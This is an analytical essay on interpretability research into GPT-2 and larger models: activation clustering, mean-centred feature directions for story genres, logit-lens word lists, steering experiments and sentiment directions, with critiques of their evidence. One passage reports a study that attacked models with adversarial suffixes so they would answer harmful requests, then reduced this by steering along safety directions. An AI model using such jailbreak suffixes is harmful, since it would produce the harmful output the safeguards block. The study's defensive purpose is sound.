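### Arithmetic that GPT-2 cannot do

Jorgensen then compared seven datasets of short strings. He kept the number of tokens constant, because even a space after the equals sign can change how GPT-2 divides a string into tokens.

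| Dataset | Strings |
|---|---|
| Addition | "x + y =" for whole numbers from 0 to 24 |
| Multiplication | the same, with "*" instead of "+" |
| Addition and multiplication | a mixture of the two |
| Shuffled addition | addition strings with their characters in random order |
| Random-token addition | "x + y =" with random tokens in place of the numbers |
| Training text | the first five tokens of sentences from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data |
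| Random tokens | five random tokens |

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured 0.0% accuracy for GPT-2 small on each of five kinds of addition prompt, although they note that how the model splits numbers into tokens also affects this score. Any groups in Jorgensen's arithmetic data are therefore unlikely to reflect correct answers.

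The singular-value curves for the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-2 small were steepest for addition and multiplication, and flattest for training text and random tokens. Random-token addition had a flatter curve than real addition, although both used the same format. Jorgensen concludes that the format alone does not explain the result and suggests that GPT-2 may represent integer addition in the same way across inputs.

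The random-token control rules out an explanation based only on the format, but it also makes the strings more varied. Small numbers occur in similar contexts, so their initial vectors are probably more alike than those of random tokens. Less varied inputs would give less varied activations even if GPT-2 had no representation of addition. Filling the same format with another set of similar tokens, such as 25 colours, would be a fairer comparison. Multiplication also had almost exactly the same curve as addition, so the curve can't be evidence for a feature specific to addition.

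t-SNE did separate addition from multiplication in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. But every string in one dataset contains "+" and every string in the other contains "*". An attention head that copies some information about this symbol to the last token is enough to create two groups. To show that GPT-2 represents the operation as well as the symbol, the groups would have to survive a change of notation, such as "3 plus 4 is".

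Some of the shuffled strings lay among the addition strings at layers 1 and 4 but had moved away by layer 7. Jorgensen suggests that early layers may not distinguish "2 + 2 =" from "+ 2 2 =". Both end in "=", which may explain the overlap. One way to check is to see whether the shuffled strings that lay among the addition strings were mostly those that kept "=" at the end. Jorgensen guesses that at layer 7 the shuffled strings are grouped by the order of "+" and "=".

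### Five languages

To test less regular text, Jorgensen plotted texts in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. In GPT-2 small, t-SNE separated the five languages clearly at layers 2 and 11, with small overlaps. After the last layer, it showed little separation between French, Spanish and Portuguese.

Jorgensen infers that GPT-2 small recognises the language of a text. The plots are consistent with this, but different languages use different words, so counting tokens would also sort most of these texts. An untrained GPT-2 would be a useful control. So would ending every text with the same token, such as a name that all five languages share, because any groups at that token would have to come from the earlier text.

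Jorgensen attributes the overlap after the last layer to the similar tokens of the three Romance languages. If he means the tokens in the texts, the overlap would be expected to be at least as large at layer 2, where activations should still depend heavily on the input tokens, but it is smaller there. A better version of his explanation is that the last layer mostly reflects the next token, and the three languages share many common short tokens, such as "de". The few coordinates that dominate similarities in GPT-2 small's last layer might also hide differences between languages.

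Many of the groups unexpectedly looked like strands rather than round clusters, and Jorgensen does not know why. One possible explanation is that the texts differed in length. He cites Cai and colleagues, who found that activations in several layers of GPT-2 small lie on a spiral sheet, with earlier positions nearer the centre. If the last tokens of the texts were at many different positions, their activations might form a strand for that reason alone.

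### Family stories

GPT-2 XL can answer simple questions about a story, so Jorgensen used it to compare the effects of a question and its answer. Every story used the same template about a family of artists, with a father, a mother (the "matriarch"), two children and the mother's brother. Each character's name came from a list of ten names. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The name of Morgan's brother is", and he analysed only the activation of "is".

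He built three datasets. In the first, the answer was always Taylor. In the second, the question was always about the brother. In the third, both were true. He removed questions about the brother from the first dataset so that it wouldn't overlap with the third.

After the first layer, the groups followed the mother's name. Jorgensen points out that this name appears more often than any other, and suggests that the first layer gathers information fairly evenly from the whole text. But the mother's name is also the closest to the end of the prompt, which could also explain the grouping. Adding more mentions of another character early in the story would help separate the two explanations.

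Near the last layer, the stories about the brother formed groups by his name, which was the correct answer. The stories with the answer Taylor formed groups by the relation in the question. GPT-2 XL's activations still differed by relation at this point, even though the relations all led to the same answer and no longer needed to be distinguished. Every prompt ends in "is", so the last token can't explain these groups, but the token just before it can, because it names the relation.

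The third dataset held the answer and the relation constant, but its stories still formed groups. Jorgensen found that the groups matched the name of the "cousin". He thought this might reveal a source of errors, because weak versions of GPT-3 sometimes gave the cousin's name instead of the brother's, and larger versions ranked the cousin's name second most likely. But the printed template contains no cousin. Either the experiment used a different template or "cousin" refers to another character, so it's unclear what these groups represent.

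Some grouping by another character's name is unsurprising. Once the answer and the relation are constant, only the other names can vary, and t-SNE can enlarge a small difference if there are no bigger ones nearby. The groups show that GPT-2 XL's last activation still contains some information about another character, but not that this information is strong or affects the answer.

PCA reconstruction was more informative. Jorgensen used the main components of the dataset with both properties constant to reconstruct the other two datasets. The stories that shared only the relation were closer to the target in the early layers, while those that shared only the answer were closer in later layers. The same reversal appeared in the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs.

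The changing size of the offset can raise or lower both curves, as he notes, but it doesn't readily explain why they cross. A small flaw in the design doesn't readily explain it either. If the names were random, about a tenth of the stories about the brother would also have the answer Taylor, which would make that dataset look more similar to the target. That would reduce the late advantage of the stories that shared only the answer. The crossing is therefore good evidence that the relation matters more early on and the answer matters more later. It doesn't show that either has a direction, because texts can lie close to the same subspace without differing from other texts by a constant vector.

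### The same question in different words

Jorgensen also added questions to short stories in different genres. In GPT-2 XL, t-SNE separated the genres and the questions after the first layer. He then used fantasy stories followed by a request to continue the story as the target for PCA reconstruction. Science-fiction and sports stories with the same request were closer to this target than fantasy stories with a question about genre. He concluded that the question affects GPT-2's computation more than the genre does.

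This comparison favours the question because Jorgensen measures the activation right at the end of it. Texts with the same question share their last several tokens, while the words that reveal the genre are further back. Fantasy stories without a question were at first less similar to the target than fantasy stories with the genre question, but they became more similar from about layer 35 of 48. Jorgensen's explanation is that a plain story and a request to continue it are both likely to be followed by more story. This fits the results for repeated letters, where the grouping also came to depend less on the end of the prompt and more on the output.

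Jorgensen reworded the question about genre to separate wording from meaning, and compared all the versions with the original, using only fantasy stories and a single principal component. The original asks for the genre of the story, then requests a one-word answer, and ends with "A:".

| Text after the story | What it shares with the original |
|---|---|
| Genre question with its words reordered | meaning and the whole one-word instruction |
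| Genre question without the one-word instruction | meaning, most words and the final "A:" |
| "The genre of this story is:" | meaning, but only the colon at the end |
| Question about how likely the story is | the whole one-word instruction |
| Request to continue the story | the final "A:" |

In GPT-2 small, the reordered question was very similar to the original at every layer. But "The genre of this story is:" was less similar to the original than either text with a different meaning. Jorgensen takes this as a sign that GPT-2 small relies on superficial similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2 XL, the reordered question was closest to the original, followed by the two other versions of the genre question and then the two texts with different meanings. He suggests that larger models may be better at detecting when differently worded tasks need similar computations.

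Shared endings can't explain the order in GPT-2 XL, because the likelihood question has the same long ending as the original and still scored lower than a version that shares only a colon. But the offset makes the result hard to interpret. With one uncentred component, the score is close to a raw cosine similarity with the average activation for the original question. For example, if the offset has a squared length of 60 and two texts share nothing else with the target, remainders with squared lengths of 20 and 60 give cosine similarities with the offset of √(60/80) = 0.87 and √(60/120) = 0.71. The first text looks more similar only because the rest of its activation is shorter. Repeating the experiment after mean-centring would show whether the order stays the same.

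Even if it does, the last layer may mainly show that GPT-2 XL predicts a genre word after all four versions of the question. That would be an achievement, since the prompts differ in wording, but it wouldn't imply that GPT-2 XL reaches this output in the same way each time or represents "a question about genre" as a direction. Jorgensen calls the evidence on model size limited.

*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) also reports clearer groups in larger models. It uses t-SNE plots of prompts for three tasks: classifying sentiment, adding numbers and answering questions. The tasks partly overlapped in distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2 small, mixed only at the boundaries in GPT-2 small, and were well separated in GPT-2 medium. The paper links this to the idea that tasks become easier to decode linearly as models grow, but t-SNE doesn't test linear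 decoding. With a perplexity of 3, the plots also reflect only a few close neighbours of each prompt. The three tasks use different words and symbols, which could help separate the groups. Each point is an average of the last layer's activations over all the tokens in a prompt, and a few coordinates, or the first token alone, can dominate that average.

### Surface form and the parts of GPT-2 that matter

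Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts, but by the connections that contributed to the model's answer rather than by activations. For each prompt, they estimated how much each of the 32,491 connections between components of GPT-2 small contributed to the model scoring the correct answer above a wrong one. They kept the smallest set of connections that made up 99% of the total contribution, used PCA to reduce each prompt's set to 20 numbers, and grouped the prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.

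Two prompts can depend on the same connections and still have different activations. For example, the same attention head might copy "Mary" in one prompt and "Tom" in another. The clusters are therefore evidence about which parts of GPT-2 matter for a prompt, but not about whether a feature has a direction.

The prompts came from two tasks. In one, GPT-2 had to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other, it had to continue a repeated sequence of names. The method produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. It may have grouped the prompts by wording rather than by task, since the sentences and the lists of names look very different.

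Comparisons within a task are more useful here. When Rai and colleagues replaced names with labels such as "Person X", clustering exactly separated the prompts with names from those with labels, although the logic of the task was the same. They had fixed the number of clusters at two but gave the algorithm no information about which prompts contained names. A mixture of passive sentences and active sentences with two name orders split less cleanly. Most of the active sentences with each name order fell into their own cluster, while the passive sentences were spread over all three clusters.

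Rai and colleagues then checked whether these differences mattered to the output. They kept the 5% of connections most important for one kind of prompt and replaced the signals along the others with signals from an altered prompt. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the connections selected for names scored 0.73 on names but only 0.56 on labels. Those selected for labels scored 0.83 on labels and 0.60 on names. For the sequences, however, connections selected for one pattern length also worked for the others. Some changes in surface form, but not all, therefore affect which connections matter in GPT-2 small.

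*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that name order in particular matters. It groups prompts from the same sentence task by the attention heads involved in each one. In GPT-2 small, the main split was between prompts that mention the recipient first and prompts that mention the giver first, even though the order doesn't affect the answer. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the prompts instead fell into groups based on finer details of their wording. Neither pattern was clear in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

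## Story genres, from a group of texts to a direction

No single token marks a story as fantasy, so genre is a harder test than an arithmetic sign or a language. Jorgensen chose genre because it seemed less obvious that a model would represent it, although GPT-2 writes stories well enough that one might expect it to. He first looked for groups in the activations, then extracted a direction for each genre and used these directions to classify texts and steer GPT-2's writing.

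### Six hundred similar stories

Jorgensen had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each of three genres, fantasy, science fiction and sports, with prompts such as "Write a fantasy story. It should have 8 lines." He set the sampling temperature to 1 so that the stories would vary. In t-SNE plots of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the stories grouped by genre, and he concluded that the model represents genre after some intermediate layer.

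He warns that stories produced in the same way may share more than their genre and length. Jorgensen and colleagues print samples from a later version of the dataset that support this. Two of the three fantasy samples begin "In a realm where dreams", and the crowd "erupted" in both sports samples. A program that only counted words could probably sort most of these texts by genre, so the groups are weak evidence that GPT-2 represents genre as something more than vocabulary.

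When Jorgensen added questions to the stories, the question affected GPT-2 XL's activations more than the genre did, although he measured them right at the end of the question. The same texts could also test whether genre has a direction. Let m(g, q) be the average activation for stories of genre g followed by question q. The additive model predicts that

m(fantasy, q₁) − m(sports, q₁) = m(fantasy, q₂) − m(sports, q₂)

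for any two questions. If GPT-2 XL gave genre more weight when asked about it, the difference would become longer but still point the same way, which is compatible with a direction. If the difference pointed elsewhere after another question, genre would have no fixed direction at that token. Jorgensen doesn't report this comparison.

### Extracting a direction by mean-centring

Mean-centring can also turn a set of texts into a candidate direction, because subtracting the average over ordinary text from the average over the fantasy stories removes the offset b. Jorgensen and colleagues let the strength of the feature vary from one activation to the next, so the subtraction gives

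d = ᾱf + (v̄ − v̄′)

where ᾱ is the average strength, and v̄ and v̄′ are the average remainders of the stories and of ordinary text. If both sets of remainders average out to zero, d tends towards ᾱf as the sets grow. The unknown ᾱ affects only the length of d.

This derivation assumes that f is the same in every text and that the remainders have nothing in common. If all the fantasy stories share some other component m, such as one for GPT-3.5's style, d tends towards ᾱf + m, and adding more stories from GPT-3.5 doesn't remove m.

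The derivation also assumes that the remainders are independent. Jorgensen and colleagues define the average over all token positions, but the tokens of one story share its characters and plot. Two hundred stories of 100 tokens each therefore provide far fewer than 20,000 independent observations.

The baseline is 200 texts of fewer than 500 tokens from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. If a few of these are fantasy, d becomes slightly shorter but keeps its direction. A difference in length between the stories and the baseline texts can distort d more. Suppose that the averages include the first token, that its activation is thirty times as long as the others, and that the stories have 100 tokens and the baseline texts 300. The first token then contributes 0.3 of an ordinary activation's length to the stories' average and 0.1 to the baseline's, so d contains a component that has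 nothing to do with genre.

### Reading a direction as a list of words

To check what a vector d represents, one can treat it as if it were GPT-2's final activation and rank all tokens by wₜ · d, where wₜ is the vector that GPT-2 uses to score token t. This is an application of the *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Jorgensen and colleagues report these top five tokens for layer 29 of GPT-2 XL (some are only pieces of words):

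| Genre | Plain average | After mean-centring |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce |
| Science fiction | the same five | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar |
| Sports | the same five | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

The plain averages give the same words for every genre because they contain the offset. The score wₜ · (b + f) is the sum of wₜ · b and wₜ · f, and at this layer the offset largely determines the ranking. By layer 40, "enchanted" had risen to sixth place in the plain fantasy list, but the words above it were still ones like "massive".

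The lowest-ranked tokens after mean-centring include "Anyway", "NYT" and "Stuff" for fantasy, "ETF" and "Tweet" for science fiction, and "Basically" and "Otherwise" for sports. These tokens are typical of news sites and blogs, so each vector partly represents the difference between a story and a web page.

The lists show that mean-centring finds something related to genre, but they don't show that genre has a direction. Since the ranking is linear,

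wₜ · d = (average of wₜ · x over the stories) − (average of wₜ · x over ordinary text)

"Enchanted" tops the fantasy list if its average score rises the most, even if different stories' activations raise that score in different ways. In early layers, the list may also reflect the words in the stories, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. The centred fantasy list at layer 1 includes "Elven", "warrior" and "realms".

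Researchers still use mean-centring on current models. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) represented a word in Gemma 3, a model that reads text and images, by its activation minus the average for 100 other words. They then optimised images until their activations aligned with a word's vector. Even when the vectors came from layer 1, GPT-5 recognised the intended animal in more than half of the animal images, though it was told that each showed an animal. This is a stricter check than a word list, because the vector has to carry over from text to images. But each vector comes from a single word, so the experiment doesn't test whether a feature keeps its direction across different texts.

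### Separating sports from sports stories

Jorgensen noticed that the words for sports, which included "trembling", "clenched" and "glory" at layer 29, had more to do with sports stories than with sport, so he subtracted the average of the three genres instead. The top words became "applause", "clinch", "cheering", "cheers", "spectators" and "scoreboard", with "Wembley" and "referee" further down.

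The lowest-ranked words also changed, to "habitable", "sentient", "Cosmic", "colonization" and "interstellar". The algebra explains why. If each genre's average is b + s plus its own genre vector, where s is what all stories share, the subtraction gives

f_sports − (f_fantasy + f_scifi + f_sports)/3 = ⅔ f_sports − ⅓ f_fantasy − ⅓ f_scifi

The offset and the story component cancel, but the result contains negative amounts of the other two genres. A text about space travel would score low on this vector even if it also described a football match. Averaging over fifty genres would reduce each unwanted component to a fiftieth.

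### A fantasy classifier

A direction for fantasy should also separate fantasy stories from other texts. Jorgensen built a vector from some of the fantasy stories and some of the training texts. He then scored other texts (fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and ordinary training text) by the dot product of their activations with the vector.

He measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen fantasy story scores higher than a randomly chosen text of another kind. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average. In GPT-2 small, the best result was close to 0.95, at the output of the tenth attention layer. In GPT-2 XL, attention outputs also did better on average than the residual stream, but the residual stream's results varied less in the intermediate layers.

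A vector that only distinguished stories from training text would do much worse. Suppose the other texts were one third science fiction, one third sports and one third training text. Such a vector would always rank fantasy above the training text but would separate it from the other stories no better than chance, for an AUC of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67. An overall AUC of 0.95 requires the three values to add up to 2.85, so each must be at least 0.85. With that mixture, the vector must also contain information that distinguishes fantasy from science fiction.

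Jorgensen picked the best layer using the same texts he reports the AUC on, so the figure is slightly too high. All the stories came from GPT-3.5, so the classifier may depend on the fantasy words that GPT-3.5 uses most often. Human-written fantasy, or reviews of fantasy films, would be a better test. Jorgensen did not expect the method to beat the best text classifiers and saw it mainly as a way to check a vector's quality.

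### Steering towards a genre

Jorgensen tested whether GPT-2 uses the direction d by adding c × d to the residual stream at one layer at each generation step, where c is a chosen coefficient.

He steered GPT-2 small at layer 6 with c = 60, using the average for fantasy minus the average for sports. Given a prompt about a son kicking a football, the model wrote about a strange creature at a lake and an enchanted land. He also steered GPT-2 XL at layer 25 with c = 180, using the average for science fiction minus the average for sports. The resulting story contained time travel and an interstellar war, but it was about a football game with a referee, which is surprising because the vector had sports subtracted from it.

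Jorgensen and colleagues ran a more systematic test on GPT-2 small. They gave the model the first half of each story and had it write 80 tokens while they steered it towards another genre. To steer it, they added the vector to the last token at layer 3 with a coefficient of 60. They then counted word stems that occurred at least twice in one genre's stories and never in the others'. In all three comparisons, words from the target genre were more frequent than in unsteered text, and words from the original genre were less frequent.

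So the vectors do affect GPT-2's output, but the word stems came from the same stories as the vectors. A simple explanation for the effect is that later layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 3 is still part of the total at the end, where it can directly raise the score of "enchanted". The test can't distinguish a model that has switched to writing fantasy from one with a bias towards fantasy vocabulary. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the drop in the original genre's words comes from disruption alone.

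In the additive model, adding d once gives an ordinary text as much of the feature as an average fantasy story has. As written in Jorgensen's thesis, the algorithm doesn't rescale d before multiplying it by the coefficient c, so a coefficient of 60 adds sixty times that amount. This may partly compensate for adding the vector at only one token, when a real fantasy story would have the feature at many. Still, successful steering at this strength doesn't show that GPT-2 responds the same way to amounts that occur naturally.

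### Steering away from toxic text

In the same paper, Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-2 small continue the first halves of 95 toxic online comments, and compared four vectors for making the continuations less toxic. Two were mean-centred, one made from 500 "loving" texts by GPT-3.5 and the other from a set of non-toxic comments. The third was the plain average of the loving texts, and the fourth came from the single pair of prompts "Love" and "Hate". They tuned each method's settings to minimise toxicity, and used two other language models to rate the output's toxicity and sentiment.

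The mean-centred loving vector gave the least toxic and most positive text, and did better than the plain average of the same texts. The vector from non-toxic comments reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. This suggests that the choice of dataset gives some control over which feature is steered. But neither rating measures whether the text makes sense, and tuning only for low toxicity can favour settings that make the model write harmless nonsense.

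They also tested mean-centring on a larger model, GPT-J-6B, using six tasks with right and wrong answers, such as naming the capital of a country. Steering with plain averages of activations from worked examples gave 29.2% accuracy at layer 15, and mean-centring raised this to 45.7%. Mean-centring did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it would help.

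### Why an average proves little by itself

Subtracting one average activation from another almost always gives a nonzero vector. Suppose each fantasy story shifted GPT-2's activation by the same distance but in its own random direction. The average shift over 200 stories would still be about 1/√200, or 7%, of that distance. A researcher could call this vector the fantasy direction, even though it would only reflect which stories happened to be in the set.

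Splitting the texts in half exposes this kind of accident. Let D be the true difference between the average fantasy activation and the average ordinary activation, which one could measure exactly only with unlimited texts. Two estimates from separate sets of texts are

d₁ = D + e₁ and d₂ = D + e₂

where the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and average zero. The expected value of d₁ · d₂ is then |D|², because all the terms with errors average out. The expected squared length of each estimate is |D|² + N, where N is the expected squared length of its error. In a space of many dimensions, the cosine similarity of the two estimates is therefore about

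|D|² / (|D|² + N)

If each estimate uses n fantasy stories and n ordinary texts, and activations typically lie a distance σ from their group's average, then N = 2σ²/n, so doubling the number of texts halves N. For example, if σ is three times the length of D, the expected similarity is 0.31 with 8 texts per group, 0.85 with 100 and 0.97 with 500. With Jorgensen's 200 stories per genre, each half would contain 100.

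The two halves need separate baselines. If both estimates subtract the average of the same 200 ordinary texts, they share the error in that average. With 100 stories in each half, equal scatter among stories and ordinary texts, and no real difference between the two groups, the expected similarity would be (1/200)/(1/100 + 1/200) = 0.33 instead of 0.

The split-half check detects noise, but it can't detect two features mixed into one average. Suppose half of the fantasy stories shift the activation by (2, 0) and the other half by (0, 2). With enough stories, any random half gives an average shift close to (1, 1), so the split-half similarity is close to 1. The average vector also works perfectly as a classifier, because every fantasy story scores 2 on it and every unshifted text scores 0. Yet no story shifts the activation in the direction (1, 1). Detecting the mixture requires splitting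 the stories by kind and comparing the two resulting vectors, which are at right angles in this example.

### A thousand directions from stories

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extracts directions from stories on a much larger scale and runs both kinds of check. The models have 8 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so the results don't apply directly to GPT-2. The 1,036 features are contrasts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty versus deception, rather than genres. The method is still close to Jorgensen's, but without several of its weaknesses.

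For each feature, two language models wrote 1,000 stories that express a concept and 1,000 that express its opposite, in five languages and ten formats such as diaries, fables and memos. The stories came in pairs with the same setup. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations of each story's tokens, leaving out the first 50, and subtracted the average for the opposite from the average for the concept. This subtraction cancels the offset and much of what the paired stories share. The full set of about two million stories cost roughly $500.

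Their split-half results closely match the formula above. The first row of each kind in the table gives an estimate of the noise, from which the formula predicts the second row.

| Stories | Number per side in each estimate | Measured similarity | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled independently | 8 | 0.39–0.47 | (used for the estimate) |
| Sampled independently | 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
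| Kept in matched pairs | 250 | 0.988–0.990 | (used for the estimate) |
| Kept in matched pairs | 500 | 0.994–0.995 | 0.994–0.995 |

The noise estimate is about four times smaller for the matched pairs, presumably because a shared setup affects both stories similarly, so its effect cancels out.

Vectors computed from only 8 stories per side classified new stories with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, although two such vectors had a similarity of less than 0.5. So a good classifier can use a poorly estimated direction. For the same reason, the AUC of 0.95 for Jorgensen's fantasy classifier is weak evidence of how precisely he had found a direction.

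To see whether the directions depended on the kind of story, Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, format or story-writing model at a time. They built a vector from the remaining stories, used it to classify the omitted stories, and compared it with a vector built only from the omitted stories.

| Left out | Median AUC on those stories | Median similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
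| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
| One format | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One story-writing model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

These similarities are strong evidence that the features keep roughly the same direction across different texts, at least in these models. They are much higher than the similarity of 0 in the example with two kinds of fantasy story. But each story-writing model contributed 500 stories per side, so noise alone should have lowered the similarity only to about 0.99. The measured similarity was 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees, so part of each vector reflects which model wrote the stories. Jorgensen's genre vectors may have the same problem, because GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories behind them.

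Vocabulary is another possible explanation. Counts of words and word pairs separated the English stories for a concept from those for its opposite with a median AUC of 0.986. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore took ten features, replaced the 60 most distinctive words of each with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and extracted the vectors again. In Qwen3-8B, eight of the ten new vectors had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the lowest value was 0.78, for a feature about utilitarian arguments. Replacing 60 other words instead left the similarity at 0.98 or above. So most of these directions don't depend on a short list of distinctive words, though less distinctive words could still contribute. The same test would be easy to run on GPT-2 with the fantasy stories.

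Related concepts had similar vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the Qwen vectors into families of similar vectors, and described fifteen of these families, such as "honesty and owning up" and "caution and safety". The average similarity within a family ranged from 0.35 to 0.76 across Qwen, Llama and Gemma, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. The Qwen result is partly circular, because the algorithm chose the families for their high similarity in that model. But the same families had average similarities of 0.37 to 0.71 in Llama and 0.35 to 0.74 in Gemma, which were not used to choose them.

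Many of the 1,036 directions overlap. In Qwen, "warmth against coldness" and "empathy against indifference" had a similarity of 0.943. The two vectors differed by more than the noise in their estimates, but a text that scores high on one will usually score high on the other. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested the vectors outside the stories. They searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for the highest-scoring examples of each feature, and had another language model judge the marked words. Every feature had at least one confirmed example in each model family. This standard is easy to meet, since the judge was given up to 128 candidates for each side of a feature from each source, and it confirmed only about half of all the candidates.

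For steering, they added each vector at every token of the answer, at up to half the typical length of an activation. The judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, stayed on topic and read fluently. They combined these into a score that was low if any of the three was low, and it averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 at each model's best setting. Stronger steering expressed the concept more clearly but made the text worse. When Qwen was steered towards the opposites of the concepts at the highest strength, 47% of its answers were highly repetitive.

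One experiment included the random vectors that the genre test lacked. Scherbakov and colleagues attacked the models with suffixes designed to make them answer harmful requests, then tried to counter the attack by steering along safety-related directions. On a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, this reduced Qwen's average from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same strength reduced it to 0.377, so about a third of the reduction would have occurred with an arbitrary vector. For Llama, the safety directions reduced the average from 0.340 to 0.201, and random ones only to 0.332. Neither made much difference in Gemma, where the attack had mostly failed.

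## Positive and negative sentiment

Changing one word, such as "wonderful" to "terrible", can reverse the sentiment of a film review, but it can't turn a sports story into a fantasy story. Sentiment therefore allows a more direct test of whether a feature shifts activations by the same vector in every text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models with a similar design. They concluded that one direction captures most of what these models represent about sentiment, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. Most of their measurements come from GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4b or Pythia-2.8b, and their main tests on real reviews used the two Pythia models.

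### One template and five methods

Every prompt had the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were both positive, like "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, like "horrible" and "hated". Tigges and colleagues chose 85 adjectives, used 55 to find a direction and kept 30 for testing. They applied five methods to the activations of the adjectives.

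| Method | Direction | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | average for positive adjectives minus average for negative ones | labels |
| Linear probe | weights of a classifier that separates the two groups | labels |
| PCA | line along which the activations vary most | none |
| K-means | from the average of one cluster to the average of the other, after an algorithm sorts the activations into two clusters | none |
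| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | line along which swapping activations between prompts changes the model's prediction most | labels and output |

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had these cosine similarities:

| | Linear probe | PCA | K-means | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.831 | 0.869 |
| Linear probe | | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| PCA | | | 0.880 | 0.799 |
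| K-means | | | | 0.726 |

A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the directions found by the five methods, which is normal for unrelated vectors with 768 entries. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods give noisy approximations of the same direction.

### How independent the agreement is

Some of this agreement was inevitable, because all five methods used the same adjectives in a template built to vary sentiment and little else. This is clearest for the mean difference and the probe. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples and the probe's weights start at zero, the first step of fitting moves the weights exactly along the mean difference. Researchers usually penalise large weights, which keeps the final direction close to that first step. The similarity of 0.991 between the two directions therefore adds little evidence beyond what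 either method provides alone.

The K-means direction is also a difference between two averages. If K-means had sorted the adjectives exactly by sentiment, its direction would have equaled the mean difference. The similarity of 0.831 implies that it put some adjectives in the wrong cluster.

PCA found the sentiment direction without labels, largely because of how the adjectives were chosen. When two groups of equal size have averages that differ by a vector D, that difference adds |D|²/4 to the variance along D. PCA finds roughly this direction if nothing else varies as much. That is likely for a list of clearly positive and clearly negative adjectives, but less likely for ordinary text, where topic, grammar and many other things also vary.

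DAS provides the most independent comparison because it finds a direction by its effect on the model's output. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.869 with the mean difference, an angle of about 30 degrees. But DAS used the same adjectives as the other methods, so their agreement doesn't show that different kinds of text share the direction.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) compares directions computed from different datasets in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. For the emotion direction, Khan and colleagues took the average activation for texts labelled with joy, love, excitement and gratitude and subtracted the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The other two directions were the mean difference between positive and negative film reviews and the mean difference between positive and negative tweets. The emotion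 direction's cosine similarities with these two were only 0.04 to 0.23. They rose to between 0.55 and 0.72 after Khan and colleagues removed from the emotion vectors the main component of variation among 12,810 neutral texts.

That single component accounted for over 99% of the variance among the neutral texts. It may mostly reflect text length, because Khan and colleagues' averages included the first token, whose activation is often very large. They also left this component in the sentiment vectors, which may have lowered the corrected similarities.

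The corrected similarities are far above the 0.02 to 0.03 typical of random vectors in these models, so the emotion data and the sentiment data share a direction to some extent. But a similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, which suggests that the shared adjectives contributed a good deal to the much closer agreement in GPT-2 small, although the two studies used different models.

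### From adjectives to other words

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the K-means clusters could classify words outside the training set. At layer 0 of GPT-2 small, before any attention head or MLP has changed the activations, accuracy was 100% for new adjectives and 83% for verbs. GPT-2's initial vectors for individual words therefore already contain information about sentiment.

Accuracy on the verbs was 100% from layer 1 to layer 11, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the template always pairs a positive adjective with a positive verb, so an attention head could copy the adjective's sentiment to the verb. The test sets may also have been tiny, since all the reported percentages for adjectives and verbs are multiples of one twelfth.

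Adverbs in sentences about a traveller were a harder test. Accuracy in GPT-2 small was 50% at layer 0, no better than chance, and 84% at layer 6. In GPT-2 medium, it reached 95% at layer 11 of 24. The direction therefore seems to apply to more kinds of words in the middle layers than at the start. After the last layer of GPT-2 small, accuracy fell to about a third for both adverbs and adjectives. One likely reason is that an adjective's activation at that point mainly serves to predict the next token, which is always a comma in the template.

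### Ordinary web text

To test the sentiment direction on ordinary text, Tigges and colleagues used the same reconstruction of GPT-2's training data as Jorgensen. They measured the component of each token's activation along the direction in GPT-2 small's first layer, and had GPT-4 label a sample of tokens as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 0.1% of tokens with the highest values and the 0.1% with the lowest, the direction found by K-means classified tokens with 78% accuracy, compared with 80% for the mean difference, 81% for PCA, 86% for DAS and 89% for the probe.

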